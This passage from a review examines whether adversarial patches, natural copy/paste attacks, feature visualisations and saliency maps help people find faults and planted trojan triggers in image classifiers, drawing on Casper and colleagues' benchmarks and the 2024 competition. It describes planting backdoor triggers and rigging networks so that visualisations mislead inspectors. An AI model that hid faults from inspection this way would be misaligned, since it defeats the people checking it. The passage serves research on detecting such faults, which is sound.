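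Loss gradients can change sharply even when the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show this by adding a small ripple, ε·sin(mx), to the loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 for each rippled value, but the gradient with respect to that value can change by as much as 10. An attack step of 0.02 crosses about thirty ripples, so the attack gains almost nothing by following them, but they could still affect the picture it produces. Loss gradients also become very small when the network is confident. With logits of (12, 1), the factor p₂ is about 0.00002, and slight irregularities can then determine the signs in a one-step attack's picture.

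If logit gradients can take any form, it is odd that they usually have some structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that they do because a network's logits also contain a rough model of what images of each class look like. They trained variants of a ResNet on CIFAR-100 to strengthen or weaken that model, followed each network's logit gradients to generate images, and had a separate network classify the images.

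| Training | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Generated images classified as intended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0 | 59.5 |
| Penalty on gradient length | 76.6 | 80.1 |
| Image model strengthened | 72.2 | 72.8 |
| Image model weakened | 74.9 | 16.4 |

The network in the last row classifies photographs better than the one above it, but its pictures are far less clear. The clarity of the pictures therefore depends on something other than how well the network classifies.

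Another of their results is more encouraging for inspectors who use a substitute. They used each network's gradients to choose the least important pixels in a photograph, replaced these with the average colour, and tested the ordinary network on the result. The ordinary network did better when the pixels were chosen using gradients from the networks in the second and third rows than when they were chosen using its own. A substitute can therefore be a better guide to which pixels the ordinary network doesn't need. This may be because the same backgrounds are unimportant to different networks, and it doesn't show that a substitute would reveal an unusual fault.

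### Pictures that someone has manipulated

A feature visualisation is an image made from noise to activate one unit of a network as strongly as possible. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which these images have nothing to do with the unit's normal behaviour. In one example, a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its visualisation shows a donut. They added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from synthetic images with 99.49% accuracy and switches the unit from detecting feathers to detecting donuts when the image is synthetic. Doing this for the whole last layer of Inception-V1 lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With a different method, they gave all 512 units in a layer of ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, without any loss of accuracy.

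Few inspectors will face a manipulated network, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary one, Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activity caused by a class's visualisation with the activity caused by photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, activity for the visualisation differed from activity for photographs of the same class about as much as activity for photographs of other classes did. The similarity rose only in the last third. They recommend using such pictures to form guesses but not to confirm them.

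A common safeguard is to also look at the real photographs that activate a unit most. Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, retrained networks so that both the synthetic images and the top photographs changed, while losing less than one percentage point of accuracy. In AlexNet, they could still recover a unit's original picture from its circuit, a small subnetwork that approximates what the unit does, by keeping only about 30% of the connections leading to the unit. They then designed a second attack that changed the circuits too, although it worked less well on several circuits at once.

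Adversarial perturbations have an advantage here because they start from a real photograph and nobody can fake the change in the network's answer. But each is one of many perturbations that would have changed the answer, and these experiments don't show whether someone with access to the weights could make an attack produce a harmless-looking one.

### Evidence that visible content matters

Despite these problems, the visible content has some relevance. When Menn and colleagues divided their averaged perturbations along the object's outline, the part on the object caused far more errors than the part around it. The tested networks were not used to make the perturbations, so the errors cannot come from quirks found only in the source networks. Something on the object affects both the source networks and the tested ones.

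Menn and colleagues think this is because different networks rely on some of the same features as people, such as a crest or a fin. The two results fit that explanation, but they could also arise if all the networks had learned a fine texture on the object from the same photographs.

An inspector can run the same test on a single classifier by adding the part of an averaged perturbation that covers the shark and counting the errors. Many errors would show that the classifier uses something on the shark that other networks also use. A classifier that also relies on a watermark could give the same result, so the test cannot rule out that problem. To find out whether the fin itself matters, the inspector would have to change only the fin, for example by pasting a real fin into other photographs.

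## Can recognisable adversarial patches reveal a specific flaw?

Casper and colleagues check what a readable attack seems to show by pasting a real object into photographs. Their attacks mostly use adversarial patches, which replace only a small area of a photograph, whereas the perturbations discussed so far change the whole picture slightly. A patch computed pixel by pixel is still mostly fine texture without coherent objects. Casper and colleagues therefore have an image generator draw the patch, which limits the attack to things the generator can draw. They call the result a feature-level adversary.

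### Drawing the patch with a generator

The generator is BigGAN, a neural network that produces photograph-like images in several stages. Between stages, the unfinished image exists only as a set of internal values. Casper and colleagues add an adjustment δ to these values at one stage, let the generator finish the picture, and insert it into a photograph, where it covers a sixteenth of the area. The generator and the attacked classifier, a ResNet-50, stay fixed. Only δ changes, step by step, to

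minimise the average over x, t and l of [ J(A(x, δ, t, l), target) + λ₁ · TV ]

Here x is a source photograph, t is a random distortion such as blur or rotation, l is a random position, and A(x, δ, t, l) is the photograph with the patch in it. J is the cross-entropy loss for the target class. TV, or total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. A row of eight pixels that alternate between black and white has a total variation of 7, while four black pixels followed by four white ones have a total of 1. The penalty therefore discourages pixel-level noise but allows shapes with a few clear edges.

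Because of the averaging, the patch has to work on many photographs and in any position. If the source photographs all show bees and the target is "fly", the patch has to contain something that makes this classifier label a bee as a fly.

Casper and colleagues also tried altering only one region of a generated image. They sometimes cut out the altered part and pasted it elsewhere as an irregularly shaped patch. The square patches generally worked best.

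### Stopping the patch from depicting the target

A patch that makes the classifier answer "fly" because it shows a fly does not reveal a flaw. Casper and colleagues therefore have three optional terms, which they add to the loss when they want a "disguised" patch:

λ₂ · (how fake the patch looks) + λ₃ · (entropy of the patch's label) − λ₄ · J(patch, target)

The score for looking fake comes from the discriminator, a network trained to tell BigGAN's images from real ones. Entropy is low when a classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the second term pushes the patch towards looking like a single class, without specifying which. The last term is subtracted, so it favours a patch that doesn't look like the target on its own. If a classifier gives the isolated patch a 90% probability of being a fly, J is about 0.1. At 1%, J is about 4.6, which lowers the total much more.

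A patch disguised as something other than its target class can still resemble the target. One patch meant to make the network predict "pufferfish" looked like a crane, and the network classified it as a crane when it filled the whole image. But its colours and markings also resembled a pufferfish's, and these may be what remains visible when the patch is small.

Casper and colleagues compared this method with pixel-level patches. They made 250 patches with each of seven versions of the attack, keeping only those that the network did not label as the target when it received them alone. The pixel-level patches were the least effective. The researchers also found them less coherent to look at, but did not ask other people to name the content. Their impression was supported only by another network's confidence in what the patches showed.

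Resized photographs of the target class, pasted in as patches, produced an average confidence in the target of only 0.24%. The synthetic patches did far better, so they must contain something more effective than an ordinary picture of the target. That could be an exaggerated version of a visible feature, or a pattern that viewers miss. A very delicate pattern is unlikely, because some patches still worked after printing. The researchers printed the ten best of 100 disguised patches and photographed each beside nine objects, and the network's average confidence in the target was 31%. An inspector still can't tell from these results which visible feature matters.

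### The bee and the traffic light

In the copy/paste test, Casper and colleagues made patches that cause the network to classify bees as flies, this time without the disguise terms, and looked for anything in the patches that resembled a natural object. They saw coloured circles, and guessed that the network classifies a bee with colourful balls as a fly and that a traffic light would have the same effect because it also has coloured circles. When they pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture of a bee, the network's answer went from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

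The result with the traffic light photograph is stronger evidence than the patch itself. An attack computed the patch from the network's gradients, so the patch might work through a pattern that nobody notices, as in the earlier example of visible shapes and static. Nobody adjusted the traffic light's pixels to fool this network. The prediction could also have failed. If the patch had worked only through a fine texture between the circles, we would have no reason to expect that texture in a photograph of a traffic light. The prediction was based on a person's description of the patch, so its success suggests that the description captured something the network responds to.

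The network's initial uncertainty about the bee can't explain the result. It assigned 55% to "bee", so even if the remaining 45% had gone to "fly", the odds of "fly" against "bee" would have risen from about 0.8:1 to at least 32:1, a factor of about 40.

It is less certain that the circles are responsible. A traffic light also has a dark casing and straight edges, and it covers part of the picture. An inspector could test these possibilities separately by pasting in a plain grey rectangle, a traffic light with its lamps painted over, and coloured balls without a casing. Casper and colleagues don't report such controls, so their result is better evidence that adding a traffic light can make the classifier label this bee a fly than that the classifier associates coloured circles with flies.

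### Elephants and other cases

Casper and colleagues show copy/paste attacks for four pairs of classes. In one, a blue object makes the network label an Indian elephant as an African elephant. Another reverses the roles in the bee example by pasting a bee into a photograph of a traffic light, with "fly" again as the target. They include this attack to show that the patch depends on the source photographs as well as the target. They don't claim that it reveals a flaw, since a bee is quite similar to a fly.

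Other patches suggested associations that the researchers did not test by pasting. Patches for "barbershop" had the stripes of a barber's pole, a harmless association, but patches for "bikini" showed a particular type of skin. The association with skin could be a harmful bias, and it would need the same kind of test before anyone relied on it.

They also made feature visualisations of the two elephant classes. The images for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant", so they would not have suggested the blue object. To see why this might happen, suppose a trunk adds 5 to the score of both classes, while blue adds 1 to "African elephant" and nothing to "Indian elephant". An image that maximises the "African elephant" score will be full of trunks, because they add the most. But in the cross-entropy loss, as with the teapot earlier, anything that raises both scores equally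 cancels out, which leaves only blue. A patch that minimises this loss on photographs of Indian elephants will therefore tend to show blue.

This looks like an advantage for an inspector who wants to know why a classifier confuses two similar classes. But the evidence is weak, because the researchers compared a handful of images by eye and already knew they were looking for blue.

### How much selection went into the examples

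Casper and colleagues call their evaluation a proof of concept. They chose the classes themselves and, in every case except the reversed one, allowed themselves up to ten natural patches. For each attack, they show the six of 50 source photographs on which the pasted object increased confidence in the target class the most, and they report average confidences for only those six.

Both kinds of selection can make a weak effect look strong. If an irrelevant object has a 10% chance of giving an impressive result by accident, the chance that at least one of ten such objects does so is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If an object has no effect on average but changes the target's confidence by a random amount with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best six of 50 photographs would still show an average increase of about 16 points.

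Selection of this kind would rarely produce a change as large as the one in the bee picture, so the network very probably does make that mistake, but we don't know how often. To decide whether to repair the classifier, an inspector would need the average over all 50 photographs and the results for the objects that didn't work.

Also, no independent users tested the method, because the people who interpreted the patches and chose the objects had designed it. Another inspector might have seen sweets or balloons in the coloured circles, and those objects might not have fooled the network.

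### Replacing the synthetic patch with natural images

Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, automate the search for the natural object. Their method is called SNAFUE, short for Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings. For a given source and target class, it works as follows:

1. Make synthetic patches with the generator and keep the ten that fool the classifier best.
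2. Pass these patches and 265,457 small natural images through the classifier, and record the activity in its last layer before the class scores. This list of numbers is the image's embedding.
3. Find the 300 natural images whose embeddings are most similar to that of any synthetic patch, leaving out images for which the target is among the classifier's ten most likely classes.
4. Paste each of the 300 into 50 source photographs at random positions, and keep the ten that raise the target's confidence most.

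The comparison in the third step gives less weight to embedding values that vary a lot between the ten synthetic patches. Each value's weight is 1 minus the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean, or zero if that is negative. A value with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets a weight of zero. The comparison also gives more weight to patches that fool the classifier more.

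The similarity search reduces the number of trials for each pair of classes from about 13 million to 15,000, because only the 300 chosen images have to be pasted into the 50 photographs, not every candidate. It also means that a person only has to say what the ten natural images have in common, without interpreting the synthetic patch.

Casper and colleagues first repeated the nine earlier copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew had worked. These included three of the four attacks in the earlier paper. They left out the fourth, on traffic lights, which had not produced the target answer. SNAFUE found natural images that worked for all nine attacks, and in most cases the images resembled what the earlier researchers had found. This time the network was a ResNet-18, so the weakness to natural objects is not limited to one network.

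They then attacked each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, targeting the five classes that the network most often confused with it. They also tried to make the network label ten kinds of clothing as ten kinds of traffic-related object, such as a street sign or a fire engine. A pasted image's success rate is the increase, after pasting, in the share of source photographs that the network labels as the target. The table gives the share of pasted images with a success rate of at least 50%.

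| Images pasted in | Number of images | At least 50% successful |
|---|---|---|
| Similar classes, all ten from each attack | 50,000 | 6.9% |
| Similar classes, best one from each attack | 5,000 | about 19% |
| Clothing to traffic, all ten from each attack | 1,000 | 0.1% |

For similar classes, this amounts to hundreds of candidate flaws, and many are easy to describe. Cats make the network label envelopes as cartons, and young children make it label bicycles built for two as tricycles. Black and white birds push it towards "killer whale", and red or orange cars push it towards "fiddler crab". Casper and colleagues attribute the effects of cats and children to biases in the training photographs. This is plausible, and an inspector could check the cat example by counting the cats in training photographs of cartons.

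As a control, they pasted in pieces cut from photographs of the target class, after the same amount of screening, and 10.4% of these were at least 50% successful. Natural images that mostly don't show the target succeeded about two thirds as often as these pieces. Screening 300 natural images chosen at random would be a more informative control. Without it, we can't easily tell how much the synthetic patches contribute and how much comes from trying many images and keeping the best. The same 50 photographs also seem to have been used both to choose the images and to measure their success, which would make the figures somewhat too high.

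The clothing result suggests that synthetic patches may mislead inspectors. For these unrelated classes, the synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the source photographs. Only one of the 1,000 natural images fooled it that often, though a little over half fooled it on at least one photograph. Either the search missed the right natural images, or the synthetic patches work through something that natural objects rarely have. In the second case, an inspector who described such a patch as an object and then looked for that object would not find the fault.

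### When the natural images mislead

SNAFUE can find only what its collection of images contains, and it can miss some of that too. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted trojans in a network, which are deliberate faults that make a known trigger produce a known wrong answer. When they added four trigger patches to the candidate images, SNAFUE's ten final images included the correct trigger in only two of the four cases.

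The filter for the target class sometimes fails. To turn hippopotamuses into Indian elephants, SNAFUE selected pictures of African elephants, so the network's mistake is unsurprising. In other cases, the ten images share no obvious feature, or share too many to tell which one matters. The images that turn a redbone into a vizsla, both breeds of dog, share brown animals, eyes, noses, blue backgrounds and green grass. The traffic light's casing raised the same problem. Using a natural image rules out a pattern computed to fool the network, but the image still contains many features, and someone has to vary them one at a time to find out which matter.

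### Having a model name the feature

Casper and colleagues also tried to automate the last step, in which a person says what the images share. One program wrote a caption for each of the ten images, and ChatGPT summarised the captions. This worked for the cats and the children. The summary for the black and white birds mentioned only birds, the one for the red cars left out the colour, and the one for a set of images with parallel lines reported no common theme.

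Later methods use more capable models. FEUD is the closest to the original approach. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US government research programme. FEUD computes an adversarial patch, has a model describe it, and gives the patch and description to a diffusion model, which redraws the patch as a more realistic picture. The description was correct for a planted clownfish, but for a planted apple it was "someone holding a blue and green object in their hands", and for wood grain it was birds on a branch.

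The redrawing step makes a wrong guess look as convincing as a correct one, because the diffusion model draws realistic birds whether or not the classifier responds to birds. FEUD's guesses were still often good. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) asked entrants to identify four secret triggers, all everyday objects. FEUD's developers identified three, a team that trained the image generator itself to produce patches identified all four, and an entrant using SNAFUE identified one.

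One planted fault made the network answer "punching bag" when a picture contained a potted plant, but the entrant using SNAFUE guessed that the trigger was boxing gloves. The network may well associate boxing gloves with punching bags, so the guess could describe a real association and still miss the fault. The competition could not show whether the association was real, because it only compared the guesses with the planted triggers and did not test them by pasting the guessed objects into photographs.

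Two methods from 2025 inspect classifiers without starting from adversarial patches. In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) search for words that make a diffusion model produce images with a high score for a chosen class. A language model then reads captions of these images and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on. To test the reports, the researchers added the main visual cue from each one to the prompt, and the classifier's response to the generated images increased.

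They also picked out real photographs that matched the words found for a class, and used them to train a new classifier to do well on its weakest group. On CelebA, a collection of faces in which few of the blond people are men, accuracy for the weakest group was 91.3%, compared with 47.7% after ordinary training. The words therefore seem to have identified a real problem group. But researchers already knew about this bias, and the test did not check whether adding the named feature to a photograph changed the classifier's answer.

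In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) have a language model run the experiments. It proposes a feature that the inspected model might rely on, generates or edits images with and without that feature, measures the inspected model's scores, and revises the proposal if the scores don't fit. For instance, it concluded that YOLOv8, a program that detects objects in road scenes, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

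The bee example combines two features, and Li and colleagues tested whether their method can find such combinations. It found both features in four of five artificial models that needed the two together. When either feature was enough, it found both in only one of five, probably because it stopped after finding the first. The final check of each conclusion uses generated images, and the researchers say the quality of those images limits the method, especially for rare objects.

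Nobody seems to have published a method in 2025 or 2026 that names the feature in an adversarial patch and tests that name by pasting in natural photographs. Most of the parts exist, since a program could take FEUD's description, collect real photographs of the named object, and paste them into every available photograph of the source class. It could then compare the average change in the classifier's output with the change caused by unrelated objects of the same size.

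## Do people find planted faults more often with these pictures?

In their 2023 study of trojans, Casper and colleagues planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 and had 1,000 contractors try to identify the triggers from pictures. This avoided two problems with the bee example, where nobody knew in advance what was wrong with the network and the people who interpreted its patches had designed the method.

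### The twelve faults

The researchers tampered with a small share of the ImageNet photographs, then trained an ordinary ImageNet network for two more passes over the photographs. Each fault is a learned association between a trigger and a wrong class, which they drew at random from ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Four of the triggers are patches: a smiley emoji, a clownfish, a green star and a strawberry. Pasting a clownfish anywhere in a photograph makes the network classify the photograph as "albatross". The researchers varied the patches' colours and blurred their edges because the network might otherwise have learned to rely on a sharp border. Another four triggers are styles. A program repaints the whole photograph in the style of a jaguar, elephant skin, jellybeans or wood grain. The last four are natural objects (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a donut), and for these the researchers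 changed no pixels. They used an object detector to find photographs that already contained a fork, for example, and relabelled them "cicada".

Half of the patches and styles work in any photograph. The others work only in photographs of a particular subject. For example, the green star makes the network classify a photograph as "orangutan" only when it shows a wallet. To train the network to do this, the researchers also added the star to photographs of other things without changing their labels.

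On new photographs, the patches produced the planted answer 92% to 98% of the time, the styles 82% to 100%, and the natural objects 31% to 43%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a standard accuracy test would hardly have revealed the faults.

### What people recognised

The study compared nine ways of making pictures. One computes an adversarial patch pixel by pixel. Two produce feature-level adversaries; the original version adjusts an image generator's internal values, and a newer one retrains the generator. SNAFUE finds natural images that affect the network much as adversarial patches do. TABOR, a tool for recovering trojan triggers, searches pixel by pixel with penalties on the trigger's size.

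The other four are feature visualisations that maximise either the score of the wrong class or the activity of single units in the layer before it. The Fourier version builds the picture by adding up waves of different frequencies, while the CPPN version uses a small network that computes each pixel's colour from its position.

For every trigger, each method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten with the best loss. They showed each method's pictures to a different group of 100 people, who chose which of eight options the pictures resembled. A tenth group of 100 saw the pictures from all nine methods. Nobody took more than one survey, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check. The options were images when the trigger was a patch or style, and words when it was a natural object. The researchers chose wrong options that resembled the trigger in colour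 or meaning.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Guessing would give 12.5%.

| Method | Patches | Styles | Natural objects | All 12 triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Feature visualisation, inner units, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, class score, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Feature visualisation, inner units, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
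| Feature visualisation, class score, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Pixel-level adversarial patch | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Feature-level adversary, original | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Feature-level adversary, retrained generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| All nine together | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

The original feature-level adversary was the best single method, at 47%. People who saw the pictures from all the methods did slightly better, at 49%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

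The advantage over pixel-level patches comes almost entirely from the natural objects. With pixel-level patches, 90% of people identified the fork, but only 1% identified the apple and 3% the sandwich. A generator trained on photographs can draw a convincing apple or sandwich, which probably explains most of the advantage.

How a program builds the picture can matter as much as what the picture is supposed to show. The two feature visualisations maximise the same class score in the same network, but 12% of people identified the smiley emoji with the Fourier version and 97% did with the CPPN version. An inspector who tried only the Fourier version would probably have missed the smiley.

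The two feature-level methods also succeeded on different triggers. With the original version, 98% of people identified the fork and 10% the strawberry, whereas with the retrained generator, 1% identified the fork and 69% the strawberry. There were only 12 triggers, so the ranking of the better methods could easily change with a different set.

Casper and colleagues conclude that inspectors should use several methods together, but the results show a difficulty with this. People who saw all the pictures scored 58% for patches and 81% for natural objects, while the best method for each trigger averaged 83% and 95%. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates those averages. Even so, many people apparently had the right pictures in front of them and relied on other ones.

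Patches that work in any photograph were easier to identify than those that need a particular subject, with average scores of 43% and 24% across the nine methods. There are only two patches of each kind, so the difference may be due to the objects. If the difference is real, inspectors may also struggle to find confusions like the one between bees and flies, because these also depend on the subject of the photograph.

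### How much of this is guessing?

Suppose a share k of the answers comes from people who recognise the trigger, and the rest from people who pick evenly among the eight options. The score is then k + (1 − k)/8, so

k = (score − 0.125) / 0.875

For all nine methods together, k is about 42%. It is about 39% for the original feature-level adversary and 20% for the pixel-level patch. The 42% average hides large differences between types of planted fault. The same correction gives 78% for faults triggered by natural objects, 52% for those triggered by patches, and −6% for those triggered by styles. The figure for styles is negative because people chose the right style less often than they would have by guessing at random.

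A negative share of people is impossible, so they can't have been guessing evenly. Results from the two Fourier methods also suggest uneven guessing. Their pictures helped little overall, with an average score of 12%, yet 30% and 35% of people chose the correct jaguar style, while only 1% and 2% chose wood grain. Perhaps people think a mottled picture looks more like a jaguar's spots than wood grain. Casper and colleagues suspect something similar happened with TABOR. Its pictures look essentially like random noise, but it had the highest average for styles, and 45% of people shown its pictures chose the jellybeans.

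People can also rule out options without recognising the trigger. Someone who could always narrow the choice to two would score 50% on average, and the corrected score would wrongly imply that they recognised the trigger about 43% of the time. Similar alternatives are harder to rule out than random ones, as in the experiments by Dujmović and colleagues with fooling images. An inspector, however, has no list of options to choose from.

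People probably did worse with some pictures than they would have with none. Of the 108 scores (nine methods for each of 12 triggers), 26 were 5% or lower, compared with about one expected if everyone had guessed uniformly at random. Six of the 26 are for wood grain, which may just be an unpopular answer. But the apple's 1% score comes from pixel-level patches that presumably looked more like something else.

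The survey had no group that answered without pictures, which would have shown how often people choose each answer from the options alone. The Fourier methods are a rough substitute, and their 12% is close to chance. So people identify planted patches and natural objects more often with the better pictures, by a margin far too large for the options alone to explain.

Casper and colleagues also tried replacing the people with CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Its average confidence in the correct option was at most 21% for each of the nine methods. This is another reason not to rely on classifiers in place of viewers, as Menn and colleagues had to do for most of their perturbations.

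### Saliency maps against an edge detector

A saliency map can mark a trigger only if the photograph contains it. Casper and colleagues therefore gave 16 saliency methods an advantage by running them on 100 photographs into which they had already pasted patch triggers. They used a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, both with the planted faults. They scored the maps without human viewers, by computing the correlation between each map and a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and comparing it with the correlation for a simple edge detector.

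Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. It covers one area of the photograph at a time and records how much the network's output changes. Five other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average. Four of these also alter the photograph, and the fifth is the plain input gradient. The other nine gradient-based methods did no better than the edge detector. Casper and colleagues say on their website that a method that loses to an edge detector isn't necessarily useless, but that the edge detector is not a hard baseline to beat.

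The correlation favours maps that fill in the whole patch. A 64-by-64-pixel patch covers about 8% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph. A map that marks a tenth of the patch's pixels and no background has a correlation of 0.30 with the mask. A map that marks the whole patch and three times as much background has a correlation of 0.43, although many inspectors would prefer the first. Occlusion tends to mark solid areas because it covers a block at a time, so this bias in the measure may explain part of its lead.

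This test is the closest the study comes to ordinary perturbations, since a one-step attack uses the sign of the same kind of gradient. The gradient only modestly beat an edge detector even when the trigger was already in the photograph, which is not encouraging for an inspector who doesn't have the trigger.

### The 2024 competition

The group then invited other researchers to beat the record of 49%, the score for all nine earlier methods together. Under the rules in MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*, entrants submitted ten pictures or other items, such as captions, for each of the 12 triggers, and the organisers showed these submissions to 100 people.

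A team led by Jieun Yun set a new record with a modified version of the retrained generator. According to Casper and colleagues' report on the competition, the team compared the faulty network's answers with those of a clean one to see which classes the planted fault had caused the faulty network to confuse. They used the comparison to choose among the generator's patches.

FEUD, which has a diffusion model redraw a patch from a written description, came second. Its scores for the individual triggers, as given by Reese and colleagues, average 45%, so only the winner beat the old record. It averaged 59% for patches, 63% for natural objects and 13% for styles. It did slightly better on patches than any single earlier method except the CPPN visualisation of the class score, but worse on natural objects than the original feature-level adversary. Its score for each trigger closely followed the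 quality of its description. It scored 92% on the clownfish, which it described correctly, and 3% on the apple, which it described wrongly.

Entrants knew the 12 triggers while developing their methods, so they could adjust a method until the pictures looked right. The search for the four secret triggers, all natural objects, was a cleaner test in this respect. Entrants could use any means, but they had one guess per trigger and no list of options.

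| Entry | Spoon (lawn mower) | Carrot (drum) | Chair (coho salmon) | Potted plant (punching bag) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yun's retrained generator | wooden spoon | carrot | chair | flowerpot | 4 |
| TextCAVs | spoon | carrot | chair | potted plant | 4 |
| Prototype Generation | spoon | carrot | chair | Christmas tree | 3 |
| FEUD | spoon | basket | chair | potted plant | 3 |
| SNAFUE | spoon | barrel | white dog | boxing gloves | 1 |

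The column headings give each trigger and, in brackets, the wrong class it produces. Fifteen of the 20 guesses were correct. An uninformed guess at an everyday object would almost never be right, so each correct guess is much stronger evidence than a correct choice among eight options. But most entrants had developed the methods they used, and they had up to six months. Nobody entered with a simple alternative, such as pasting common objects into photographs and recording the classifier's answers. It is therefore hard to say how much the special methods contributed.

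### Words instead of pictures

TextCAVs, one of the two entries that found all four secret triggers, produces words. Its developer, Angus Nicolson, starts with a word such as "fork" and uses CLIP's text encoder to turn it into a list of numbers. A trained linear layer converts these into a direction v in the inspected network's internal activity a. The sensitivity of a class score f to the word is then

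S = v · ∇ₐf

A large S for "fork" and "cicada" means that moving the network's activity in the fork direction would raise the cicada score. The method needs no picture of a fork, so inspectors can quickly test any word they think of.

The class's real features also have high sensitivities, so to produce word lists automatically, Nicolson subtracted a clean network's sensitivities from the faulty network's. Suppose "wings" has a sensitivity of 0.95 in the faulty network and 0.94 in the clean one, while "fork" has 0.80 and 0.05. "Wings" would be first in a list for the faulty network alone, but after subtraction "fork" is first, with 0.75 compared with 0.01 for "wings".

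*TextCAVs* (2024) treats the four correct guesses as a sign that the method could help with interactive debugging. In the survey, where people saw only five words for each class, TextCAVs came third, behind FEUD. Words were therefore no better than the best pictures for people who couldn't ask for more information, but they were enough for an expert who could try out ideas. The expert's success suggests that an inspector doesn't always need a recognisable picture to find a fault of this kind.

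Yun's method also compared the inspected network with a clean one. This should help with mistakes like SNAFUE's boxing gloves, if the clean network has the same association. But an inspector often has no clean network. If both networks learned a spurious feature from the same photographs, the subtraction would remove the feature the inspector is looking for.

### Would this work for real faults?

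Casper and colleagues warn that planted faults may be much easier to find than real ones, because networks tend to learn them very strongly. Their procedure gives good reason to expect this. For each natural object, they relabelled about one in 1,500 photographs. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs, roughly 1,280 per class, so they would have added around 850 photographs containing forks to the real cicadas. About 40% of the "cicada" photographs would have shown a fork. A watermark might be that common in a real class, but cats are probably much rarer in photographs of cartons.

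Within the benchmark, however, a trigger's strength doesn't seem to determine how easy it is to find. The styles produced the planted answer more reliably than the natural objects, but no method helped people find the styles. The chair produced the planted answer only 17.6% of the time, yet four of the five entrants found it. These rates are hard to compare exactly, because a chair in a photograph may be small or half hidden, while a style covers the whole image. Whether the method can depict the trigger in a form that people can name seems to matter more.

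None of the methods in the benchmark or the competition could do this for styles. Casper and colleagues leave open whether better methods would help or whether these triggers are too hard for people to interpret. This is a serious gap for inspection, because real classifiers can also rely on textures, like the scanner texture in the earlier X-ray example.

There is some evidence that planted and natural faults are similar. Reese and colleagues report that clean networks sometimes learned shortcuts of their own, such as associating cows with grass, which caused false alarms in automatic trojan detectors. If a detector confuses the two, planted faults are at least a reasonable place to start. But the benchmark gives no estimate of how often people would find natural faults.

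The survey also leaves out the first step of an inspection, which is deciding which classes to examine. The researchers aimed every method at the class that the fault produces. When a trigger needed a particular subject, they also used photographs of that subject for the patches. An inspector who knows neither class would have to consider 1,000 possible wrong answers, or 999,000 pairs of classes if the trigger needs a particular subject. The pictures for a class without a planted fault may also resemble some object, and the survey had no option for "nothing is wrong here". It therefore didn't measure false alarms, which could take up most of an inspector's time when nearly every class has no fault.

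Automatic detectors can use a trigger even if people can't interpret it. Reese and colleagues found that methods that work backwards to a trigger were arguably the most successful in their research programme. But they also say that the recovered triggers often have no identifiable features, which makes it harder for people to debug and repair the network. Recognisable pictures are therefore more relevant to understanding a fault than to detecting it.

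None of the conditions used ordinary adversarial perturbations, and there is reason to expect them to do badly. *DISTIL* (2025), which recovers triggers with a diffusion model, criticises earlier methods because a search over pixels often finds adversarial noise instead of the planted trigger. Noise that looks like static can make the network answer "cicada" without the fork. Adversarial training or averaging over networks could make the perturbation easier to read, but either could also remove the planted fault.

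Nobody seems to have repeated the survey in 2025 or 2026, or added ordinary perturbations to it. Some interest has moved to other kinds of model. For example, Saerom Park, a member of the winning 2024 team, co-led a team that came second in a 2026 contest on hidden triggers in language models, according to UNIST (2026), the South Korean university where Park works.

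## Do visual counterfactuals help people find spurious features?

The survey of planted faults used patches and feature visualisations, but no perturbations of whole photographs, which researchers have also tried to make readable. A visual counterfactual is an edited version of a photograph, as close to the original as possible, that the classifier assigns to another class. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give the example of a classifier that labels faces as smiling or not smiling. If the edit that changes the label to "smiling" alters the mouth, the classifier may well be using the right feature, but if the edit only makes a watermark in the corner bolder, the classifier probably relies on the watermark.

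### The nearest image with a different answer

Counterfactual explanations are also common outside image classification. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (Elliott, Law and Russell) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have granted it at £45,000. The explanation is the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. Adversarial attacks on image classifiers also search for such a change.

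To write this down, let Cⱼ(x) be the classifier's score for class j, and let i be the class it gives the original photograph x. The margin of an edited image x′ is

M(x′) = Cᵢ(x′) − (the highest score of any other class)

The margin stays above zero as long as the classifier still answers i. To change the answer with a small edit, one can minimise

(M(x′) − T)² + λ · ‖x′ − x‖₂²

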